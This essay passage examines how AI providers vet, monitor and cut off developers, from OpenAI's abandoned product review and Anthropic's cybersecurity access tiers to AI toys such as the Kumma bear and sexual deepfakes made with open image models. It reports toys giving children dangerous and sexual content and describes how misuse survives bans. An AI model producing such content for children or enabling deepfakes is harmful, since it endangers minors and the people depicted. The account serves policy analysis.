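Some of the old criteria survive as advice or as contract terms, which a developer can agree to without anyone reviewing the product before launch. OpenAI still recommends that developers require users to log in and limit the length of inputs and outputs, even though its own pilot had found little benefit from output caps. Databricks, a data company that offers OpenAI's models to its customers, requires chat products built on them to be "grounded or topical", to limit what users can ask for.

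### What a high approval rate shows

The spokesperson's remark about approvals is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 developers apply and 20 of their products are harmful. Reviewers catch 70% of the harmful products and wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful products | 14 | 6 | 20 |
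| Harmless products | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All products | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The reviewers approve 93.7% of applications and still stop most of the harmful products. If they had refused 63 applications at random, the approval rate would have been the same, but they would have stopped only one or two harmful products on average. The approval rate is high in both cases because nearly all the proposed products were harmless.

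The review also looks worse to applicants than to the public. Only 14 of the 63 refusals, or 22%, are correct, so a product that OpenAI refuses was probably fine. Yet the review reduces the share of harmful products among those that launch from 2% to about 0.6%.

Reviewers block 3.5 harmless products for each harmful one. Leaving aside the cost of running the review and the delay to everyone else, the review does more good than harm if the average harmful product would do more than 3.5 times as much damage as the average harmless product would do good. That may not be true of tools that write advertisements, where the worst likely result is more spam, but it is much more plausible for tools that find ways to break into a power grid.

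Letting refused developers reapply helps honest ones a great deal, but it also lets more harmful products through. Suppose that every refused developer reapplies once and the reviewers judge each application afresh, with the same error rates. Only about 2 harmless products would remain blocked, but the number of harmful products that get through would rise from 6 to about 10, with about 10 still blocked. In practice, the feedback that OpenAI gave to refused applicants would help an honest developer add the missing filter, but a dishonest one could learn from it what to leave out of the next application.

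An approval rate also leaves out much of the good a review can do. If the reviewers asked 300 of the 937 successful applicants to add a filter or a log-in, those products would count as approvals even though the review had made them safer. Developers who read the guidelines and dropped a bad idea would not appear in the figures.

To judge OpenAI's review properly, we would need to know how many approved products later caused harm and how many refused ones would have been harmless. The spokesperson gave neither number. The second is hard to find out, because a refused product normally never launches. OpenAI's case for ending the review therefore depends much more on the quality of its monitoring than on the approval rate.

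### Microsoft's Limited Access scheme

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to other businesses through its Azure cloud service, had its own registration system. Under Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only approved enterprise customers and partners could use the models. Each customer had to choose its intended uses from a list and promise not to use the models for anything else. A bank that had registered a tool for summarising internal documents, for example, would have had to submit another form before using the model to answer customers' questions. Microsoft could also make customers verify their information again.

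This scheme allowed for changes in customers' plans, which a single approval before launch does not. But Microsoft relied on customers to report new uses, and a bank employee who repurposed the summarising tool might not have known that the form existed.

By 2026 Microsoft had narrowed the rule. Any Azure customer can now use most of the models Microsoft sells for any purpose its terms allow. Customers have to register only if they want a model Microsoft has designated Limited Access, or if they want to change the safeguards on another model. Everyone can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to modify the monitoring for abuse, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can ask for it.

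Microsoft's reviewers can therefore concentrate on a much smaller group. Some of these customers will have good reasons for their requests. A firm that moderates social media, for example, may find that the filters block the abusive posts it needs to classify. But a customer who wants to remove safeguards is more likely to need scrutiny than one who wants to summarise documents, so each hour of review should prevent more harm. In the earlier example, the 20 harmful products might be among 100 applications instead of 1,000, and reviewers with the same error rates would wrongly refuse only 4 harmless products.

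### Vetting for cybersecurity and biology

AI companies have applied similar reasoning to their most capable models. A model that can help a program's owner find and repair a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available Claude models block most cybersecurity work for this reason, which also stops many defenders from using them.

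Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to a selected group. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase and other large companies, along with roughly 40 more organisations that maintain critical software, would use Mythos Preview for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* then announced that Mythos would join an existing programme that security teams could apply to. Since 6 October that programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

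| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them; writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration; description of the work | The same, plus evidence of a genuine testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems; need for more than Red Team Access |
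| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security-testing firm can qualify with, for example, a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without any such proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also provide public information about its services and a recent contract, test report or client reference with confidential parts removed.

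Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. On the GPT-3 form, applicants had given their LinkedIn page or written "N/A". The new identity checks are stricter, but Anthropic still takes some answers on trust. For example, organisations attest to their own security controls, including background checks on staff for the two higher tiers.

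An organisation that passes these checks may use the models only for its own security work. To serve customers, it needs separate approval for each service or product, which takes about a week. This process resembles the review that OpenAI abandoned, which also favoured constrained products. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff operate Claude and check the results before customers receive them. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for any other products, such as ones that let customers write their own prompts. A security company could therefore apply to sell a scanner that lists flaws in a customer's code, but not a chat assistant that explains how to exploit them.

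Biology has similar arrangements. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Anthropic blocks professional biology and drug-development queries on its Claude Fable models and has worked with the US government on a separate programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now describes the model of that name as available for cybersecurity and life sciences to organisations that pass the company's verification programmes.

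The wrongly refused applicants in the earlier calculation lost a product launch. In cybersecurity, a wrongly refused defender may be left with weaker tools than its competitors or an attacker who has found another model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives security firms a competitive advantage, so AI companies have power over which of them succeed.

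Anthropic's rules for small firms can delay legitimate testers, while a criminal group can use an open-weight model without applying to anyone. Suppose two experienced testers left a large company six months ago to start their own firm, which is still too young for the small-firm route. They could qualify with a recent credit for finding a flaw, but the credit has to be in the new firm's name, so their discoveries at the old company might not help. They could probably get Defense Access while they waited, but that tier doesn't cover the testing they sell.

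Anthropic has tried to reduce the harm from its mistakes. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one can start on the lower tier while the review continues. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. As in the calculation, these rules should help more honest applicants than dishonest ones, but reapplying also gives a determined impostor repeated chances to find better documents.

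### When an approved product changes

A review before launch covers the product as it was on the day of the application. The hotel in the earlier example might later let the tool post its replies automatically because the manager no longer has time to edit the drafts. The model and the instructions would be the same, but the product would have lost the constraint that made it safe.

OpenAI could detect some changes of this type. Its employees told Shevlane that the company could automatically check whether every request still began with a prompt it had required, and that staff sometimes got test log-ins from developers and tried the products themselves. The automatic check wouldn't have shown that the hotel's manager had stopped reading the replies, but staff with a test log-in might have found out if they had looked for it.

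A product can also become harmful because of what its users do. AI Dungeon was a text adventure game in which GPT-3 continued a story that the player guided. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using it to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI detected this through its monitoring and asked the game's developer to add a filter. Some players complained that the filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company was well prepared for political misuse but was "somewhat surprised" by this case. A reviewer who played the game for an afternoon before launch could easily have missed this risk too.

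The model may also change. In March 2023 OpenAI told developers that gpt-3.5-turbo would move to newer versions automatically unless they chose a fixed one. A video of a product using the old version might not reliably show how it behaved with the new one, even if the developer hadn't changed the product.

Some misuse never involves a product that a provider could review. In 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had no access to the API, so he persuaded a PhD student who did to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted roughly one self-help article a day, with very little editing, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice, without OpenAI intervening. Porr pointed out to Shevlane that nothing in the text was obviously wrong. The problem was that readers didn't know a machine had written it, and OpenAI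 couldn't see that from its servers.

Anthropic's programme addresses some of these weaknesses by enforcing conditions continuously. On its developer platform, a team's workspace stays inactive until its security settings meet the requirements. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes the extra users. Someone could still borrow a colleague's access, as Porr did, and software can't easily tell whether a client really authorised an attack on its network. Anthropic therefore requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access if it finds any.

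## Monitoring and cutting off products after launch

Since OpenAI stopped reviewing most products before launch, it has had to find the harmful ones while people are already using them. Its software can check every request to a hosted model. These checks work best on content that is dangerous whoever asks for it, and much less well on a product such as a talking toy, where the danger depends on who is listening.

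### From a flagged request to a closed account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the company's main detection tools. They include classifiers, which are models that estimate whether text breaks a rule, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

OpenAI added checks for hazardous information when it released GPT-5. So far, they target biology and chemistry. A classifier sorts each request by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model.

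A developer may have thousands of users, only one of whom is asking about pathogens, so OpenAI recommends that developers send a safety identifier with each request. This is a code that stays the same across a user's requests. The developer creates it by scrambling the user's username or email address, so OpenAI can tell that two requests came from the same person without receiving a name. When a user looks suspicious, OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees none of it. For a clear violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely. It can also notify the developer, whose staff can investigate because they know which user the code belongs to.

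OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. Suppose a toymaker uses each toy's serial number as its identifier, and a child's older brother gets the toy blocked. The toy will stay blocked even after the family gives it away, unless the maker assigns it a new identifier. But a maker that issues new identifiers freely lets real abusers back in, and OpenAI relies on developers to prevent this.

Developers don't have to send user identifiers, but doing so can protect their other users' access. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may cut off only the user concerned if the developer sends identifiers. Otherwise, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation.

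### What a toy's traffic reveals

When a child speaks to a toy, the model's provider receives the child's words along with instructions that the toy's maker sends with every request. These may include an instruction to talk like a friendly bear to a five-year-old. The provider also has the model's replies, the time of each request and the name on the account.

The provider of a model used in a toy doesn't see the child or the age range printed on the box. A toddler and her grandfather who share the toy may have the same identifier, which reveals neither person's age. If the model's instructions are only to be a cheerful companion, the provider has to guess the audience from the conversation. Age matters because much of what is unsafe for a small child is ordinary for an adult. An explanation of how to light a match is useful on a camping trip, so a classifier that flagged every such answer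 would mostly interrupt adults.

A model provider may not know which toys use its model. Alilo sells a talking plastic bunny for children as young as three. After researchers found that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers, OpenAI had to check whether Alilo was using its API, as Ars Technica reported in December 2025 in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

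### The Kumma bear

The same researchers, from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, had drawn much more attention a month earlier with their findings on Kumma, a $99 teddy bear. FoloToy of Singapore had built the bear on an OpenAI model. In *TOYLAND REPORT 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) warned that AI toys could have "disturbing conversations", and Kumma's were the worst. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light the matches, and discussed sexual fetishes at length. Some conversations lasted up to an hour, and PIRG noted that safeguards can fail over that time, according to FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*.

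OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG's report came out. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that FoloToy had violated its policies. OpenAI also said that it monitors developers to make sure nobody uses its services to harm minors, but the timing suggests that it learned about the bear from PIRG.

FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only its Kumma bear. *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker* recounts that it then suspended sales of all its products and began a company-wide safety audit. Combs (2025), in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns*, reports that FoloToy changed the bear after the audit. By December Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about fetishes.

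It is unclear whether the bear still ran on an OpenAI model. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI had reinstated FoloToy, but he also wrote that it was "seemingly" allowing the company back. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, though FoloToy was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at the time.

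The suspension probably lasted at least until March, since OpenAI knows better than anyone whether it restored the account. FoloToy's advertising may have been false, or FoloToy could have opened an account under another name or bought access from a reseller such as Microsoft. It could also have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which a suspension wouldn't affect. The advertising would still have been wrong in that case, because GPT-5.1 isn't an open-weight model.

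The bear became safer, whatever model it used. When PIRG retested it in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had faced a suspension, bad publicity and a halt in sales at almost the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to OpenAI.

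### What five companies asked a would-be toymaker

PIRG next examined how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. For its report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, published in March 2026, researchers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. All but Anthropic asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic information such as an email address and a credit card number, Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Anthropic asked how the researchers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

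The researchers then built a chatbot simulating a teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the researchers got access to Anthropic's platform despite its questions. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that they registered under a company name containing the words "AI Toy", which a simple keyword search would have found.

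A bear that exists only on a researcher's computer can't show whether monitoring would catch one used by thousands of children. PIRG's survey of toys on sale is more worrying in this respect. It found more than two dozen advertised as running on leading AI models. Sellers said at least five used Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors. A small toymaker might advertise a famous model without using it, but Google could have found these listings as easily as PIRG did and compared them with its customer accounts.

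OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. But OpenAI lets toymakers use its models and has said that the toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. Park (2026), PIRG's president, objects to AI companies leaving child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about". OpenAI's position may be consistent, because a toymaker can add limits that ChatGPT lacks. But someone has to check that those limits work, and PIRG did this for the Kumma bear when it was already on sale.

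In reply to the March report, OpenAI told PIRG that all developers must follow its strict policies, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that if she were in the companies' place, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

Such a list would be useful and would require only one extra question at sign-up. A dishonest maker could lie on the form, but many of the makers in these cases seem to have been careless rather than deceptive, and they would have little reason to hide that a teddy bear is for children. Once the provider knew a product was for children, it could apply a stricter classifier to that account and flag the match-lighting instructions that it has to allow elsewhere.

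OpenAI's current advice to developers doesn't go that far. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers whose applications serve minors to follow separate guidance for under-18s. It has also published teen-safety policies, but it only encourages developers to adapt them for their own filters, and a policy written for teenagers may not suit a three-year-old.

The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, has previously criticised providers for asking too little of the firms that build on their models, calling the safety requirements for products built through APIs "almost nonexistent". Six months later it looked again at the policies of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that none had made the changes it recommended.

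### Harm before detection

The most obvious objection to relying on monitoring is that somebody has usually been harmed by the time it works. OpenAI's checks for hazardous information include a seven-day deadline. If a provider gave the same deadline to the maker of an unsafe toy with 2,000 owners who each talked to it twice a day, they would have another 28,000 conversations with it before the provider cut it off. OpenAI acted much faster against FoloToy, but only after PIRG had done the testing.

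Outsiders still detect most of the problems. In its November 2026 tests of seven toys, PIRG found that Alilo's bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first finding. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs gave the researchers a list of ten places to look for knives. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on.

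That month NBC journalists tested a plush cat called Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, whose maker advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. The toy described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online after NBC contacted them.

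Retailers may be better placed than model providers to stop an unsafe toy, because they know what the toy is and who it is for. But many of the Amazon listings that PIRG and other groups found promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Ten days later, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many of these toys and introducing strict safety checks for new ones.

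These cases strongly support testing toys before launch. PIRG exposed Kumma by buying one bear and talking to it for up to an hour at a time, and a model provider could easily do the same. The argument for such testing is weaker for products whose users invent most of the content, such as the text adventure game AI Dungeon.

### Private conversations

Monitoring AI Dungeon reduced privacy even for players who had done nothing wrong. In 2021, when the game's developer, Latitude, added the filter that OpenAI wanted, it said that its staff might read private stories that the filter flagged. Many players had assumed that nobody would read them. If the filter flagged an innocent phrase, staff might read a harmless story. A more accurate filter would therefore protect players' privacy as well as interrupt them less often.

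Later that year OpenAI clashed with Jason Rohrer, a game designer whose website, Project December, let people design their own chatbots using GPT-3. One man had used it to simulate conversations with his dead fiancée. OpenAI asked Rohrer to filter the bots' output, restrict what users could design and add automated monitoring. Rohrer considered the conversations private and refused, so OpenAI withdrew his access. The site carried on with other models.

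OpenAI had a much better case for intervening in AI Dungeon, where the material sexualised children, than in Project December, where the people most likely to suffer were adults who had chosen to use the site. Still, the site could have harmed a grieving user, and without monitoring, Rohrer and OpenAI would probably not have found out.

Toys make this conflict worse, since small children need the most protection but can't meaningfully agree to surveillance. A child may tell a toy bear her name, her school and what her parents argue about, and scrambling her identifier doesn't remove any of this from the text. PIRG found that two toys, Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, so a toy may also pick up the voices of visitors who don't know what it is. A provider could reduce the intrusion by having software check the conversations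 and letting staff read only the passages it flags.

### Suspension and appeal

A suspension can seriously damage a business that has broken no rules. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer since January 2023 describes losing an account without warning. Workflows the customer had set up for the business and its clients stopped overnight. In another post, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes receiving a warning while building ordinary business software. The developer appealed and explained the project in full, but OpenAI's answer didn't identify the prompt or the rule at issue.

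These posts give only the customers' side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it didn't disclose. However, PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake* quotes a notice in which OpenAI acknowledged that an error had led to incorrect suspensions and said it was restoring access. Customers can appeal through a link in the deactivation email or an online form, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*.

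Customers can appeal, but it is hard to argue against an accusation without knowing what it is. OpenAI has some reason to be vague, because a spammer who learned which prompt had triggered the classifier could reword it. That reason is much weaker for an established firm whose identity the provider has confirmed. The provider could tell such a firm which rule it is suspected of breaking, give one example, and let it keep serving its existing users during the appeal unless the suspected harm was severe, as with a toy that discusses sex with children.

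A better appeals process wouldn't help a developer that a provider cuts off for commercial reasons. Anthropic did this to Windsurf, which sells an AI coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. *AI Neutrality* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's executives openly said they wanted to avoid helping their main competitor. Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, also competed with Windsurf's.

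A prudent developer will keep a second provider's model ready in case the first cuts off its access. This protects honest firms from mistakes and from rivals, but weakens suspension as a safety measure. A toymaker that loses access to one model can move its toy bear to another within days, and the new provider may never learn why the first one cut it off.

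## Image generators and sexual deepfakes

Stability AI could not cut off people who downloaded Stable Diffusion and used it to make sexual deepfakes, the way a provider can cut off a toymaker whose bear talks to children about sex. Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show real people naked or in sexual acts without their consent. Before release, Stability AI could choose the model's training data, the filter that came with it and what the licence forbade. After release, model hosts could remove altered versions, payment firms and app stores could put pressure on businesses, and prosecutors could bring cases against whoever ran the finished product.

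People made sexual fakes with photo editors and face-swapping software long before 2022, but it took skill and time. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dates the shift to text-based tools to that year, when two new models could turn a line of text into a convincing photograph. OpenAI kept the first, DALL-E 2, on its own servers, removed explicit pictures from the training data, and blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make deepfakes of particular people. The second, Stable Diffusion, reportedly leaked on the anonymous forum 4chan before its release date, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*.

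Hosting a model doesn't prevent this abuse if the provider allows it. In late December 2025 people began using the image editor in xAI's hosted Grok to undress others in photographs. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Unlike the developer of a released model, xAI could change Grok for every user at once.

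### Training data

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web that included pornography and some images of child sexual abuse. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered out adult content. Users complained that the new model was bad at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on sexual content with SDXL in July 2023, although it didn't say whether it had in its technical report.

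They then counted the altered versions of each generation on Civitai, a popular host for image models. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

| Generation | Adult content in training data | Altered versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per other version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
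| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The number of sexual versions fell by 99.5% between the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, but the number of other versions also fell by almost 99%, so hardly anyone was adapting Stable Diffusion 2.x for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to other versions is a fairer measure of the filter's effect, and it fell by more than half. It could still understate the effect, since some people who mainly made landscapes may have left because the model was also bad at nudes. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes to the model's design may have contributed to the fall. Most sexual versions also aren't deepfake tools, because they depict invented people. The figures suggest that a filtered model is a poor starting point for sexual images, but they don't show how many deepfakes the filter prevented.

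A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is of little use without testing. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence, that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data for Wan, its open-weight video generator. Cui and colleagues nevertheless attribute 66.5% of the sexual deepfake videos in their study to Wan. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply. They also reviewed what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models had published, and none of the developers reported testing what a model could do after fine-tuning on sexual material.

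Stability AI now describes filtering as routine, but its *Stable Safety* promises it only for versions of Stable Diffusion "developed exclusively by Stability AI". This excludes the original model, because outside researchers led its development. Its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* for the year to April 2025 says the company tested all its models for the ability to produce child sexual abuse images and found no problems. A British police unit helped test Stable Diffusion 3 before release and couldn't get it to produce such images. These tests don't cover copies that other people have since retrained.

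### Filters, licences and Stability AI's view of its responsibility

The removable filter and the licence's ban on harassment did little to stop determined users of the first Stable Diffusion from making sexual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues found that some newer licences, including Wan's, don't mention non-consensual sexual images at all. Only five of the ten video models had a licence that did.

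Stability AI has more control over its hosted services, where it screens prompts and outputs and labels the resulting pictures as AI-generated. It admits that its openly released models don't add such labels, so a victim or police officer who finds a fake can't use a label to trace it to Stable Diffusion.

In 2022, Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, responded to criticism over porn and deepfakes by saying that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity", according to Sifted, a news site about start-ups. The company was more careful when it wrote to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Stability AI (2023) argued that there is "no single 'gatekeeper' in AI" and that different actors may have different responsibilities, including cloud providers, dataset compilers, app developers, users and social media platforms. It said that training-data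 filters, output filters on its hosted services and the licence could together help prevent misuse.

That describes the industry accurately, but the actors on the list don't have the same opportunities. Before August 2022, only Stability AI and its partners could decide what the public could download. Everyone who acted later had to deal with copies already in circulation. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued soon after the release that both OpenAI and Stability AI had foreseeably failed to prevent misuse and shared responsibility for the harm. They included OpenAI because its published work on DALL-E 2 had prompted others to build similar models.

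### Models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face

Someone who wants pictures of a particular actor can fine-tune an image generator on a small set of photographs and share the result, usually as a small add-on file. To measure how common such files had become, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai for *Deepfakes on Demand*. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total since November 2022.

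They then checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants were meant to depict a real person. About 96% of these depicted women. Some of the Civitai variants depicted people who were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

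Not all these models were for sexual images. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they had to rely on the models' tags. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude". These figures may be too low, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Civitai did allow models of real people, so an uploader could advertise a model of an actor with a fully clothed portrait, and others could download it to make sexual images. Hugging Face had a stricter policy, which forbade content published without the consent of the people shown, but the researchers still found almost 200 such models there.

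Civitai also helped people commission this work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 requests for which Civitai users offered payment between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 were for images or models of real people, and some were explicit despite the rules.

Civitai was more successful at keeping out models for child sexual abuse images, where it made more effort. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. But *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) later classified 1,105 models on eight hosts as offering sexual content involving minors, a category that isn't limited to realistic images.

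### After Civitai changed its rules

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. In May it banned all models made to recreate a real person's likeness, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

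In the broadest measurement of what followed, Wang and colleagues searched eight hosts for image models advertised for purposes that at least one host prohibited or restricted. They had found 23,947 by May 2026. The day after Civitai's April 2025 announcement, an archive site added a large batch of models copied from Civitai. About 12% of the models in the study were still available through the archive after their original host had banned them. The number of new models advertised for such purposes on Civitai barely changed, from 451 that April to 446 in May.

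The last figure covers every type of prohibited model, including ones that copy cartoon characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 depict real people, so the figure does not show that banning such models had no effect. If the researchers could count only models still on Civitai when they searched, the figure also omits those the site had deleted. The evidence that old models survive deletion is much stronger. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) are more positive about Civitai's policy on real people's likenesses and cite it as proof that a host can act effectively.

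Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. An automated detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, more than three years after its first release. Users of the board also shared links to 1,451 explicit models, nearly all on one archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them.

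Over half of the deepfakes (55.8%) showed people who weren't celebrities. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%, but one of the main sites they examined allowed only celebrity targets, so part of the increase comes from using different sources. The technology has also changed. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, so someone who wants to abuse a classmate no longer needs a model trained on her. This weakens a ban like Civitai's. A moderator can recognise a model named after an actor, but a general model for explicit images isn't named after anyone, may have lawful uses and can be used to target anyone.

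### Payment firms and app stores

Payment processors seem to have had more influence over Civitai than any licence did. They don't need to own rights in the model or prove a breach of contract, because a business that can't take card payments will usually change its rules. App stores have similar power. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexual deepfakes, according to the headline of an NBC News report that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites. But the stores have also missed many apps. Medeiros and colleagues mention investigations that found more than 100 "nudify" apps on Apple's and Google's stores.

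This pressure works only on businesses that need a payment processor or an app store, so it doesn't affect a person who runs Stable Diffusion at home. Card companies also answer to their shareholders, and a host trying to satisfy these companies may remove lawful adult art along with the deepfakes.

### San Francisco's suit against undressing sites

In August 2024 David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued the operators of sixteen websites that offered to "undress" women and girls in photographs. His *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) alleges that the sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Some claimed to require the pictured person's consent but accepted any picture, while advertising that users could "see anyone naked". Chiu accused the operators of breaking state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography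 and child pornography, as well as California's unfair competition law.

The named defendants in *People v. Sol Ecom* are five companies, registered in the United States, Britain and Estonia, and one person in Estonia. Chiu also listed fifty unnamed defendants so that he could add operators he hadn't yet identified. He didn't sue any developer of an image generator, although the complaint says that the sites exploited open-source models and that older versions keep circulating after developers add safeguards to new ones. He also didn't sue the companies whose services the sites relied on. Users of one site could sign in with a Google, Discord or X account and pay through services such as PayPal and Apple Pay.

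The complaint suggests a reason for this choice, alleging that the operators intended to create these images and that this was the main purpose of their sites. Chiu would have found it much harder to make that claim about Stability AI, whose model most people use for other things.

By June 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney had settled with one defendant, Briver, which ran two of the sites. Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites. His office's *City attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) also reports that ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and that some of the companies that register web addresses had helped. MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025) reports that the case against the other defendants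 was continuing. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) adds that legal experts expected wider free-speech challenges.

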